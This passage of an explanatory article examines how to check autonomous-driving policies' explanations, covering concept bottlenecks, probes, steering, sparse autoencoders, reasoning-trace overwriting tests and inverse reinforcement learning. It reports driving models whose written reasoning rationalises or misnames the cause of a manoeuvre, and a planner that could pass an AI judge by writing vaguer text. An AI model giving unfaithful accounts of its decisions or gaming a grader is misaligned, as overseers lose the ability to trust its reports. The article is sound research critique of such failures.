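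Tomov mentions data from public roads around Las Vegas as well as the test track, but a human was driving the car that made the public-road recordings for the 99-person study, so they don't show CW-Net steering in city traffic. Nobody has yet shown that the system prevents crashes, and on their project page the researchers call it a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. They also say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

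Better predictions don't show that the explanations are true, either. If the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" is always active just before the car stops, a driver who watches for it will predict the stop even if the concept didn't cause it.

### Is the explanation causally faithful?

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the final stage uses only the concepts to decide. He writes that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered it. That can't be true of the whole car, because the backup system did the braking in the cyclist test. But the claim has a sound basis for the planner's own choices, because the scene can affect the reward, and therefore the choice, only through the concept values.

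A concept's value can contain more than its name describes. Suppose two candidate trajectories both go straight and slowly through the same intersection, one of them 0.3 m further left. The same labels apply to both. If the concept values contained only what the labels describe, both trajectories would get the same reward and the planner couldn't choose between them. Since CW-Net nearly matches the original planner's driving, its concept values very probably contain extra information.

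Researchers call this leakage, and it can produce a misleading explanation. In an invented example, the only concept is "close to another vehicle", and the reward is the negative of its value, so the planner chooses the candidate with the lowest value. The neighbouring car is in the same place throughout.

| Scene | Candidate | "Close to another vehicle" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pothole present | Straight on | 0.96 | −0.96 |
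| Pothole present | 0.60 m to the left | 0.93 | −0.93 |
| Pothole filled | Straight on | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Pothole filled | 0.60 m to the left | 0.93 | −0.93 |

The car swerves when there is a pothole and otherwise goes straight, so the pothole determines the choice. Yet the display shows at least 90% for "close to another vehicle" in both scenes, and anyone watching it would attribute the swerve to the other vehicle. The value behind that reading did cause the swerve, but it partly encoded information about the pothole.

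One remedy is to round every value to 0 or 1, producing what *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* calls a hard bottleneck. In the table, all four values would become 1, and the planner would have no basis for choosing. The paper gives two reasons why hard bottlenecks perform worse than soft ones, which keep the decimals. First, the list of concepts may leave out something the decision needs. Second, the classifier usually predicts each concept separately, so it can't use the fact that some combinations are impossible, such as an animal with both fur and scales. Soft bottlenecks make up for these gaps through leakage, which makes them harder to interpret.

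CW-Net's second set of labels has the same weakness, because "fast" and "stopped" are separate yes-or-no predictions that could both be high. CW-Net's training also encourages leakage, because the concept classifier and the reward layer learn together, and the classifier can reduce the total error by encoding any extra information that helps reproduce the old planner's choice. Leakage can still occur when the classifier is trained on its own first.

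An engineer can look for leakage by changing something a concept shouldn't depend on. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* does this for a range of models and finds that irrelevant features affect concept predictions in many of them. For the invented car, filling the pothole should leave "close to another vehicle" unchanged, but in the table it lowers the value for the straight path from 0.96 to 0.90.

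A concept can also respond to the wrong thing without leakage. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that concept bottlenecks, like other networks, learn statistical associations and can't distinguish spurious ones from real causes. If stopped vehicles in the recordings usually stood beside a certain kind of wall, the wall alone might activate "approaching stopped vehicle". The concept's label would then give a good reason to brake and conceal the incidental cue. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, add that small disturbances in the input can also disrupt these networks. Kenny and colleagues accept that CW-Net can't show why a concept activated.

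The fixed list of concepts is another limit. Neither of the preprint's lists contains "pothole", so CW-Net could never identify the hole as the reason for the invented swerve. Its concept for closeness to another vehicle covers gaps under 3 m, which is too broad to help much. If the swerving car is 1.9 m wide and drives in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, the sideways gap to a vehicle alongside is 1.1 m when that vehicle is 0.3 m from the lane line, and 2.3 m when it is 1.5 m from the line. Both gaps get the same label, though only the first gives much reason to move over.

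Five of the eight labels in the first list also describe the car's own steering or speed rather than the scene. An explanation such as "The car went left because the left concept was active" doesn't explain to the passenger why the car went left.

### Information that is present and information that is used

The preprint also describes a simpler design, in which the original planner drives and a classifier reads concepts from its internal descriptions. This explains the planner that is actually driving rather than a substitute. However, the researchers warn that the explanations may be less faithful, because the planner doesn't use the classifier's output.

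A classifier of this kind is a probe. The simplest probe takes the activations h at some layer of the network (the numbers it computes there) and estimates the probability that a concept is present:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate, for example, roads with potholes from roads without. The weights define a direction, and the probe's output for "pothole" is higher for activations further along it.

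If the probe recognises potholes correctly in 96% of new images, the activations contain information that correlates with potholes, but the policy may not use it. The first layers of a network preserve most of the picture, so a good enough probe could read almost anything from them, including the colour of the neighbouring car. And if most potholes in the probe's training images were on busy roads, the probe may have learned to recognise traffic instead. A poor result is equally hard to interpret, because the policy may store the information in a form that a single direction can't capture.

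To find out whether the policy uses the information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output. This is the internal counterpart of a scene edit, and one common method, steering, adds a multiple of a direction s to the activations:

h′ = h + αs

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) steers driving models along directions taken from probes, to test whether those directions affect the models' output. The probes learned from standardised activations, each measured in units of its own standard deviation, so the paper divides each probe weight by that standard deviation before steering. For an activation with a standard deviation of 10, a weight of 1 becomes 0.1. Without this correction, steering would follow a different direction from the one the probe found.

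The paper's steering experiments covered only layers in the language part of the models and didn't include an extensive search for the best layer or position. A change in the output is therefore good evidence that the direction matters, but the absence of a change is only weak evidence against that.

The size of the push is also a problem. A fixed α may be too small to have an effect in one scene and large enough to produce activations the network has never had in another. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) avoids a fixed value by exchanging one concept for another at the same strength. If v_A and v_B are directions of length 1 for concepts A and B, the exchange amounts to

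h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B

The paper then checks whether the model behaves as if the picture showed B when it actually shows A. For the invented swerve, A could be "pothole" and B "shadow". If the offset dropped from 0.60 m to nearly zero after the exchange, the policy would be using the difference between a pothole and a shadow.

### Experiments that change the path

*Words in Motion* (2024) applied steering to networks that forecast how road users will move. It fitted a direction between hidden states with opposite properties, such as high and low speed. Moving the hidden states along that direction changed the predicted path, which shows that the network uses the direction, at least for physical quantities such as speed, acceleration and heading. This does not establish that a planner uses a concept such as "pothole" in the same way, because speed directly affects every predicted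 position.

In a more recent experiment on a navigation model that follows verbal instructions, *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) computed an average direction from acting immediately towards reasoning first. Steering along this direction raised the share of cases in which the model reasoned to between 20% and 100%, depending on the setting, compared with 1.6% to 3.0% for random directions. Like a placebo edit, the random directions show that disturbing the network isn't enough to produce the effect.

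The researchers then tested the direction in the real world, in about 40 trials across 8 scenes. They ran the unmodified model first and steered it if an operator recorded a failure, which meant that the model had committed to a wrong choice or got stuck in a loop. With steering, it recovered from 59.3% of the failures, so the direction found in simulation had carried over to real scenes without retraining. But the figure is based on a few dozen failures at most, and a person had to notice each one first. The experiment changed whether the model reasoned before moving, which is a much broader property than its response to one object.

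*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) steers robot policies towards the activations typical of successful attempts. When a steered attempt succeeded, its activations stayed close to the average of earlier successes. When it failed, they either moved only part of the way or drifted back to the pattern of earlier failures. The paper takes this as confirmation that these regions of the activations are linked to carrying out the task. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because success would produce success-like activations even if they had no influence on the next movement. For example, a robot with a firm grip on a cup receives different camera images from one that has dropped it. A better test is to compare the success rate of steered robots with that of robots whose activations are shifted equally far in a random direction.

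The CADET audit of SparseDrive also intervened inside the driving policy, but it set an object's description to zero, which removes all of the planner's information about that object at once. Intervening on a concept direction could be more selective and remove, for example, only the information that the neighbouring car is close to the line.

### Sparse features

Probes find only concepts that somebody has labelled. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels to find directions in the policy's activations, so it could reveal a feature for fresh tar that no investigator had thought of.

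Individual neurons rarely have a single meaning. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains that networks often learn more features than they have dimensions and store them as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents a pothole as (1, 0), a shadow as (−0.5, 0.87) and a close vehicle as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so its value alone is not enough to identify which are present.

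A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x, a list of d numbers, and learns a larger dictionary D of m directions, where m is greater than d. It then describes x as a mixture of these directions:

x ≈ Dz

Here z lists how strongly each feature is present, and training keeps most of its entries at zero. In the example, a scene with a pothole and a shadow gives the activations (0.5, 0.87). Two units of pothole, two of shadow and one of close vehicle would give the same activations. The autoencoder tends to pick the combination with fewer features, which is correct here. It can pick wrongly when a scene has many features at once.

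*Driving the Wrong Way* arranges the features in nested groups, each of which has to reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest group learns general features, and the larger ones add more specific ones. The smallest group might contain "vehicle", for instance, and a larger one might add "vehicle near the right-hand line".

Gagvani and colleagues apply sparse autoencoders to a driving planner. They note that other end-to-end systems offer text or extra outputs as explanations, but these don't identify the internal features that the planner uses to choose a trajectory. They examine whether the features match the car's motion and things in the image, and whether changing the features alters the driving. They also use edited images. If a feature becomes active when an image editor adds a pedestrian, and stays inactive after other edits, it is a good candidate for a pedestrian feature.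 Naming a feature only from the recorded scenes where it is most active is less reliable, since potholes and traffic, for example, may appear together in all of them.

The autoencoder's reconstruction is also imperfect, and feeding it back into the policy can move the trajectory before anyone has changed a feature. A safer method leaves x as it is and adds only the intended change. To reduce feature j from zⱼ to zⱼ′, the researcher computes

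x′ = x + (zⱼ′ − zⱼ) dⱼ

where dⱼ is that feature's direction in the dictionary.

### Testing the features behind the swerve

An invented example of such a test uses Policy A, which moved mainly because of the neighbouring car. Probes recognise potholes with 96% accuracy and close neighbouring cars with 91%. The investigator leaves the picture unchanged and sets the policy's activation along each probe's direction to its value on a plain, empty road. As a control, the investigator also makes random changes of the same size.

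| Internal change | Planned offset |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 m |
| Pothole direction set to its empty-road value | 0.53 m |
| Neighbour direction set to its empty-road value | 0.14 m |
| Both set to their empty-road values | 0.05 m |
| Random changes of the same size (average) | 0.59 m |

The probe detects potholes more accurately than it detects the neighbour, but the policy uses the information about the neighbour much more, so judging by probe accuracy would have identified the wrong cause. The random changes must be the same size as the others, because a random direction in a layer with thousands of neurons barely overlaps with any given activation, and removing it would do almost nothing.

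The results also agree with the scene edits, in which the offset was 0.52 m without the pothole and 0.12 m without the neighbour. This agreement matters because the two methods fail differently. A scene edit can leave traces in the image, while an internal change can produce a combination of activations that no real scene would cause.

A disagreement between the two edits would also be informative. If changing the pothole direction cut the offset to 0.20 m but filling the hole in the scene cut it only to 0.52 m, the direction would probably encode more than the pothole, perhaps including something about traffic. If changing the direction had no effect but filling the hole stopped the swerve, the policy might encode the pothole elsewhere as well, or the probe might have found a by-product that doesn't affect the trajectory. The investigator could then change the direction at several layers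 at once, and use the scene edit to decide whether the pothole mattered.

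## Checking the explanations a policy gives in words

A vision-language-action model can write "moving left to avoid the pothole" just before it swerves. We can read this explanation without editing the scene or accessing the network's activations, but it is faithful only if it describes what caused the swerve.

### Explanations tied to a controller's attention

Researchers worked on this problem before language models were used for driving. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, from rationalisations, which justify an action after the fact.

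Their system had two networks. A controller turned dashcam video into an acceleration and a change of course, using an attention map α^c to weight the regions of each frame. An explanation network then took in the video and the controller's outputs and wrote what the car was doing and why. In one version, the explanation network had its own attention map, α^j, and training penalised any difference between the two maps:

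L_a = λ_a Σ_t D_KL(α^c_t ‖ α^j_t)

D_KL is zero when the maps are identical and grows as they diverge, and λ_a sets the weight of the penalty. In another version, the explanation network used the controller's map directly. Without either link, the explanation network produced rationalisations. In one clip, the controller's attention was on the vehicle in front. A linked version's explanation was that the car was slowing because the car in front was moving slowly, while the unlinked version's was that the car was turning right.

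Kim and colleagues trained the explanation network on BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), which they built from 6,984 videos containing 77 hours of driving. Online workers imagined that they were driving instructors and wrote a description and a reason for each of about 26,000 actions. The workers had no contact with the drivers, so they had to infer the reasons from the video. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons are themselves rationalisations, and that nobody can collect human explanations of what the controller was "thinking".

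This limits what their evaluation could measure. Three judges rated the explanations for 250 clips, and the majority called them correct for 165 clips (66.0%) with the penalised version, 160 (64.0%) with the unlinked one and 156 (62.4%) with the shared map. These differences could easily be due to chance. The judges also could not check what the controller had used, and a rationalisation can fit a video perfectly. The link to attention is also weaker than it seems, since Kim and Canny had already found that more than half of the areas a driving network attended to had no measurable effect on its steering. Kim and colleagues left filtering out such areas to future work.

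### Written reasoning in current systems

In newer systems, one model often produces both the words and the driving. LINGO-1 (2023), from the British company Wayve, commented on driving without controlling the car. Its successor, LINGO-2 (2024), produced both a commentary and a driving path.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models generate what the company calls a Chain of Causation, a short statement that links a driving decision to its causes in the scene. The training examples for *Alpamayo-R1* came partly from automatic labelling and partly from human work. The next version, which NVIDIA released on 19 March 2026, was also trained with reinforcement learning (NVIDIA, *Alpamayo 1.5 10B*, 2026). NVIDIA reports that the larger Alpamayo 2 Super combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 2-billion-parameter "action expert".

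The outputs of Alpamayo 2 Super include a trajectory, a reasoning trace and a meta-action, which is a short label for the manoeuvre, such as "yield". NVIDIA describes these outputs as "tightly coupled" and presents them as insight into how the model decides. According to *NVIDIA Releases Open Reasoning Model for Autonomous Vehicles*, NVIDIA intends the model mainly for development, where its traces can help to train smaller models for cars. An unfaithful trace could then become a training example for another policy.

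Tesla has published less about its written reasoning. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI, described the company's driving network in an October 2025 workshop talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). A summary by Futu reports that Tesla trains its AI to explain its behaviour in natural language, and that a compact language reasoning model already runs in version 14 of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system. The summary doesn't make clear whether the AI uses this text to plan or produces it separately. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, which covers a post by Elluswamy, mentions 3D reconstruction as a way to interpret the network but doesn't mention written reasoning.

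### How text can reach the trajectory

A policy's design determines whether its text can influence its driving. In Kim and colleagues' system it couldn't, because the explanation network ran after the controller and sent nothing back to it. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes newer designs that produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, but in which the trajectory doesn't explicitly depend on the text. One practical reason for this is that writing out long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

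Other designs give the text a route to the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues describe three of them:

- AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its waypoints as one continuous sequence, so each waypoint can depend directly on the words before it.
- The Alpamayo models write one sentence, and a separate action expert then produces the trajectory from the state of the network that wrote it.
- ORION answers several questions about the scene, and its planner then works from an internal summary instead of the written words.

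Even when the text can affect the trajectory, the policy may not use it. The trajectory stage also receives information about the images, the car's past motion and often a route command. If these were enough to reproduce the human path in training, learning to use the text would have done little to reduce the training error.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared driving models trained with and without certain inputs. Removing the written reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, but removing information about the car's motion and route caused large drops. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan. Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models doesn't show whether any one model's trajectory depends on its text. A model trained without written reasoning may learn another way to plan the same path. To test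 a particular policy, researchers have to keep it fixed and change what it has written.

### Overwriting the trace

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set out a formal version of this test. The team, from Stanford, NVIDIA and other institutions, divides a trace into three steps: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification for the manoeuvre (z₂) and a meta-action (z₃). From the observation o, the policy writes these steps in order and then outputs the waypoints, a. A researcher overwrites step k with a different text, z′_k, and lets the policy continue from there. If the trace is faithful in the strict sense, then

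p(a | do(z_k = z′_k), o, z_<k) = E[p(a | z_K)]

The left side is the probability of a trajectory after the overwrite, given the observation and the earlier steps, z_<k. The right side is its probability given only the last step, z_K, averaged over the ways the policy might continue from z′_k. For the two to be equal, the change has to pass through the rest of the trace to the waypoints, and the images have to influence the waypoints only through the trace. For example, if a researcher changes the meta-action from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the planned path has to turn right.

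Few developers would want a car to satisfy this condition fully. If someone changed "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear" in the trace, a strictly faithful policy would drive on towards the pedestrian, while one that also uses the images directly might still brake. A policy can therefore fail the strict test for a good reason, but its trace is then at best a partial explanation. How much of the manoeuvre follows the text is more useful to investigators than whether the policy passes.

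Which step researchers overwrite also matters, because a policy might follow the words "move left" and ignore the reason that comes before them. Overwriting the meta-action would then change the path, but replacing "pothole" with "cyclist" in the justification would not.

Manalu and colleagues ran overwriting tests on AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION. They edited the text each model had written and kept the images and all other inputs the same.

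| Edit | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording changes but the meaning stays the same |
| Filler | Meaningless dots replace the text, at the same length |
| Delete | The text disappears |
| Mistake | A language model rewrites the decision, such as "nudge right" for "nudge left" |
| Negate | A fixed template reverses the decision, such as from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on |
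| Swap | A decision from another scene replaces the original |

The paraphrase is a control, much like the placebo in a scene edit, because a network may react to unfamiliar wording even when the meaning is the same. For each scene s and edit T, the researchers calculated

Δ_T(s) = d_T(s) − d_paraphrase(s)

where d_T is the distance between the trajectory after the edit and the trajectory from the model's own text. If the edit moves the path by 0.30 m and the paraphrase moves it by 0.25 m, only 0.05 m is due to the change in meaning.

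For comparison, they also blanked each model's cameras. Across models and benchmarks, changing the meaning of the text moved the trajectory much less than blanking the cameras did. They conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

Blanking every camera is a severe disturbance, so it isn't surprising that editing one sentence has a smaller effect. It matters more whether the car still carries out its original manoeuvre after the text is changed to describe a different one. If the trace is edited to read "nudge right" and the car still nudges left, the small change in its path is strong evidence against the trace as an explanation. A small change is much weaker evidence in a scene where both decisions lead to nearly the same path. An edited sentence may also contradict the camera images in a way that never occurred in training, and the policy may ignore it for that reason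 while still using the sentences it generates itself.

### Agreement between words and action

Many evaluations use a weaker test that only checks whether the text and the path agree. If a policy writes that it will slow down but accelerates instead, the text doesn't describe what it did. So agreement is necessary for a faithful trace, but not sufficient. A policy can plan a swerve because of the neighbouring car and write "moving left to avoid the pothole". The pothole exists, avoiding it is a good reason to move left, and the car does move left, so the sentence passes every check of agreement.

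Foutter and colleagues prove that if each step of a trace depends only on the one before it, and the waypoints depend only on the last step, then a perfect judge will find every step consistent with the others. Consistency is therefore necessary for a trace to meet their definition, but they point out that it is not sufficient, because a policy may write consistent text and compute its path some other way.

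Being able to answer questions about causes isn't sufficient either. Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models, ten of them made for driving, on 7,285 questions about what in a scene was influencing the car and what would happen if it changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below chance. They also described a changed version of the scene in words and asked models for a new trajectory. Most either overreacted or kept nearly the same path. A model's accuracy on the questions had no statistically detectable relation to the accuracy of its trajectories, although with at most 13 models, only a strong one could have been detected.

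Foutter and colleagues tested whether better reasoning goes with better driving in the Alpamayo family. They compared two versions of a model on 200 samples, one trained only on example traces and paths, and the other also trained with reinforcement learning. For each sample, a person judged whether the two explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's, separately for sideways position and distance along the road.

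Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where reinforcement had also improved the explanation. But it also improved in some cases where the explanations before and after reinforcement were both wrong about the scene, and in others where the earlier explanation was better. Accuracy in distance along the road improved by similar amounts whether or not the explanations fitted the scene, as long as the explanations before and after reinforcement were similar. The researchers call the connection between explanation and accuracy weak and inconclusive.

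That is a fair reading of a small sample split into six categories. The comparison also can't show whether either version used its explanation. Reinforcement could have improved the path and the explanation separately, or improved the path through a part of the network that the explanation doesn't affect. Only an intervention, such as overwriting the explanation, would show whether the path depends on it.

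### Five consistency checks and the Pinocchio critic

Overwriting the text many times during training is impractical, according to Foutter and colleagues, so they trained a planner to be consistent instead. They check five links:

1. Does the scene description fit the camera image?
2. Does the justification follow from the scene description?
3. Does the meta-action fit the justification?
4. Do the waypoints carry out the meta-action?
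5. Do the waypoints carry out what the justification describes?

The fifth check catches a trace whose justification describes braking but whose meta-action is vague enough to fit a path that doesn't brake. A trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks.

To automate the checks, the team gathered 40,000 traces, some with deliberate errors, and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label each link as consistent or inconsistent. They then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to reproduce those labels. In a trial with 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four people in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent examples, was 87% overall.

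The researchers next trained several versions of their own planner, which is not an Alpamayo model. They first used supervised training on example traces and paths from the United States for every version, then trained most versions further by reinforcement learning with different rewards. The table shows results on about 20,000 held-out scenarios from Germany. The distance is the average gap, over six seconds, between the planned path and the human driver's path.

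| Training | Distance from human path | All checks passed | Description fits image | Path fits meta-action | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Reward for the path | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Reward for the path, with swapped-in reasoning | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Reward for resembling expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
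| Reward for the path and for Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

After supervised training alone, nearly three quarters of the traces failed at least one check. Adding a reward for the path reduced the failures, even though that reward did not depend on the text. Adding Pinocchio raised the share of consistent traces by another 18 percentage points, while the distance from the human path grew by 3.7%, from 4.169 m to 4.324 m. The paper reports this increase as about 5%.

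Pinocchio's lead over rewarding expert-like reasoning is smaller, at 3.9 points on the German data and 2.4 points on held-out American data. Pinocchio did better on the links between the text and the path but worse on whether the description fitted the image, which is one of the hardest links for Pinocchio to judge.

Gemini also graded the finished planners. Since Pinocchio had learned from Gemini's labels, part of the improvement may come from writing in a way that Gemini tends to accept. An independent group of human judges would have been a better test. Gemini's instructions also allow a vague justification to pass, because text without a specific claim about the car's movement can't contradict the path. A planner could therefore improve its consistency by making fewer specific claims. The instructions for the second check also differ from the paper's main description, because they tell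 Gemini to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the scene description.

The version with swapped-in reasoning had the training closest to an overwriting test. Its consistency was almost the same as that of the version rewarded for the path alone. This doesn't show whether its text had more influence on its driving, because the five checks measure only agreement.

### Hazards painted into the scene

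The same researchers also tested how planners responded to unusual hazards. They had Gemini paint a hazard into 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Each hazard was meant to require both a different explanation and a different path. Gemini then judged whether the text and the path each responded to the hazard, and whether the text correctly gave the hazard as the reason for the path.

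| Planner | Text responds | Path responds | Both respond and match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Reward for the path | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Reward for resembling expert reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues describe Pinocchio's result in the last column as 1.6 times that of Alpamayo 1.5. The percentages correspond to 5 of 66 scenes for Pinocchio and apparently 3 of 65 for Alpamayo, a difference far too small to show that either is better. The more informative result is that every planner gave a matching response in words and action in less than a tenth of the scenes.

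The Pinocchio planner's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes, but its text gave the hazard as the reason in only 5 of them. The text can also describe a response that the path doesn't make. With a cyclist painted into one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 generated text saying it would yield but steered without slowing down, and the planner rewarded only for its path generated text saying it should slow down but then sped up.

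None of the planners had seen AI-generated images in training, so some failures may be reactions to the generated imagery instead of the hazard. Gemini both generated the hazards and graded the responses. All the tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether a planner that reacted too late in its first plan would have braked a moment later. Foutter and colleagues present the result as a sign of how robust the reasoning is, not as a measure of driving ability, and name closed-loop testing as the next step.

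### Training explanations written in hindsight

A policy learns to explain its manoeuvres by imitating examples, often written by people or models that knew what the car did next. The workers who wrote the reasons in BDD-X could play each video forwards and backwards. To create their training data, Foutter and colleagues gave Gemini the camera image with the driven path drawn on it in red, a plot of the path from above and a chart of the car's speed. They instructed it to explain the manoeuvre without mentioning any of these.

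Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, tested how knowing the driver's future path changes a model's explanations. They chose 100 scenes in which the driver braked hard, stopped or turned sharply. For each scene, a large vision-language model wrote one explanation with the driver's path over the next five seconds in its input, given as ten waypoints, and one without it. Everything else was the same, including the images and the instructions to work out a decision from the scene.

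Two people rated the 200 explanations without knowing how the model had produced them. Afterwards, each compared the two explanations for every scene.

| | Future path hidden | Future path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with a severe hallucination | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Preferred in direct comparison | 60.5% | 24.0% |

The remaining 15.5% of comparisons were ties. A severe hallucination was an important invented fact, such as a nonexistent sign requiring a turn. The researchers conclude that a model given the outcome tends to produce a justification for it instead of inferring a decision from the evidence.

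The experiment isolates the effect of the path well, because nothing else changed. But the scenes were deliberately difficult, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary driving. The explanations also came from a labelling model that wasn't driving, so the raters could judge whether the text fitted the scene, but not whether it faithfully explained a manoeuvre the model had made. Even with the path hidden, 29% of the explanations contained a severe hallucination, so hiding it is only a partial remedy.

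Huang and colleagues propose having the model reason about the scene and write a decision before it sees any candidate trajectories. It then receives a set of them and picks the one that fits. For an 8-billion-parameter model without further training, delaying the candidates raised the share of correct choices from 28.1% to 56.6%.

They then trained the model with a reward for choosing correctly, and accuracy rose to 76.4%. Another language model scored how well the scene supported the model's reasoning, and this score rose only from 0.431 to 0.442 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the reward also depended on whether the reasoning mentioned specific evidence in each scene, the score rose to 0.658 and accuracy to 77.9%. A model can therefore become much better at choosing a path without giving much better reasons for it. Even a high reasoning score doesn't show that the reasoning caused the choice.

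In the invented swerve example, labelling with hindsight could easily produce a misleading trace. Suppose that the recorded drivers moved left when a car in the next lane came close, and that some of those roads also had potholes. A labelling model that was told the car had moved left might give a pothole as the reason. A policy trained on these examples could learn to swerve in response to neighbouring cars while citing potholes in its explanations.

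### When the trace and the removal test disagree

Suppose policy A also writes a trace, and for the swerve it writes "moving left to avoid the pothole", although the removal test showed that it moved mainly because of the neighbouring car. An investigator can read the traces the policy writes in the edited scenes and overwrite its trace in the original scene. All the results below are invented.

| Scene | Text before the trajectory | Offset |
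|---|---|---|
| Original | Its own: avoiding the pothole | 0.60 m |
| Original | Overwritten: a paraphrase | 0.59 m |
| Original | Overwritten: giving the car on the right more room | 0.59 m |
| Original | Overwritten: staying in the middle of the lane | 0.54 m |
| Neighbour removed | Its own: avoiding the pothole | 0.12 m |
| Pothole removed | Its own: giving the car on the right more room | 0.52 m |

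The removal test should take precedence over the policy's sentence in explaining what moved the car. The test changes a suspected cause and measures the effect on the swerve. The sentence is another output of the same network, so it needs testing too, and here it fails. Replacing it with a decision to stay in the lane reduces the offset by 0.06 m, of which 0.01 m could be due to the change in wording, so its meaning accounts for about 0.05 m. The policy also gives the same reason but barely moves when the neighbour is removed, and it gives a different reason but moves almost as far when the pothole is removed.

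The trace is partly right, since the pothole did contribute 0.08 m, but it presents a minor influence as the reason for the whole manoeuvre. A single sentence can't list every influence, so an omission doesn't always mean that a trace is unfaithful, and Manalu and colleagues cite work that warns against judging a trace by its omissions alone. But an explanation that leaves out the cause of 0.48 m of a 0.60 m swerve would mislead anyone who relied on it to predict the next swerve.

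If overwriting the sentence had stopped the swerve, the result would be harder to interpret. The sentence would then have helped cause the swerve, but the neighbour could still have caused the policy to write it, and the explanation would name the wrong object. If so, removing the neighbour from the scene should make both the sentence about the pothole and the swerve disappear. Overwriting only shows whether the words affect the path, so the investigator also needs to edit the scene to find out what caused the words.

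The removal test should have this priority only if the edits have passed the placebo check. The investigator should also remove both objects together before rejecting the trace. Policy B swerves for either object, so "avoiding the pothole" would name a sufficient cause even though removing the pothole alone would not stop the swerve.

Investigators can still save time by using a trace to find possible causes to test. If the policy had written "moving left to avoid fresh tar", the investigator could have tested that straight away by removing the tar from the scene, even if nobody had thought of it before.

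## Inferring an aim from behaviour in many situations

Removal tests can show that a pothole caused a swerve, but they don't show the policy's aim. The policy may have been trying to keep the car's wheels out of the hole, or to do what human drivers usually do at such places, whether or not that helps. A single swerve fits both aims, so an investigator has to compare how well each one explains the policy's behaviour on many roads.

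### Two aims that fit every recording

The table shows two invented policies, one that protects its wheels and one that copies human drivers. The figures are average movements to the left when no neighbouring car is in view.

| Road | Human drivers | Wheel-protecting policy | Copying policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hole in the path of the right wheels | 0.57 m | 0.57 m | 0.57 m |
| Hole midway between the wheels | 0.03 m | 0.02 m | 0.03 m |
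| Smooth road | 0.00 m | 0.00 m | 0.00 m |
| Flat manhole cover that drivers avoid out of habit | 0.45 m | 0.02 m | 0.44 m |
| Sunken drain that damages tyres but that drivers ignore | 0.02 m | 0.50 m | 0.02 m |

The two policies agree to within a centimetre on the first three kinds of road, so a million more recordings of those roads would not separate them. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. The manhole cover separates the two policies because human drivers swerve there for no benefit.

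The training method is weak evidence of the aim. If the recordings included manhole covers, a policy trained by imitation would reduce its error by swerving at them, so copying is the first aim to suspect. If the recordings included none, both policies would have almost the same training error.

Ruling out copying would still leave more than one possible aim. A policy that aims to protect passengers from jolts would also avoid the hole and the drain and ignore the manhole cover. To distinguish that aim from protecting the wheels, an investigator needs to test the policy with something that damages a tyre without causing a jolt, such as broken glass. Each test rules out only the aims that would have produced different behaviour, and somebody has to think of those aims first.

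### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from observed behaviour to look for the reward function, which gives each situation a number (*Learning from humans*, The Gradient). Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng give driving as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write down, because a driver trades off several things at once. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features and try to learn it from an expert's driving.

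A reward function explains the behaviour if no other action would have led to more reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the condition as

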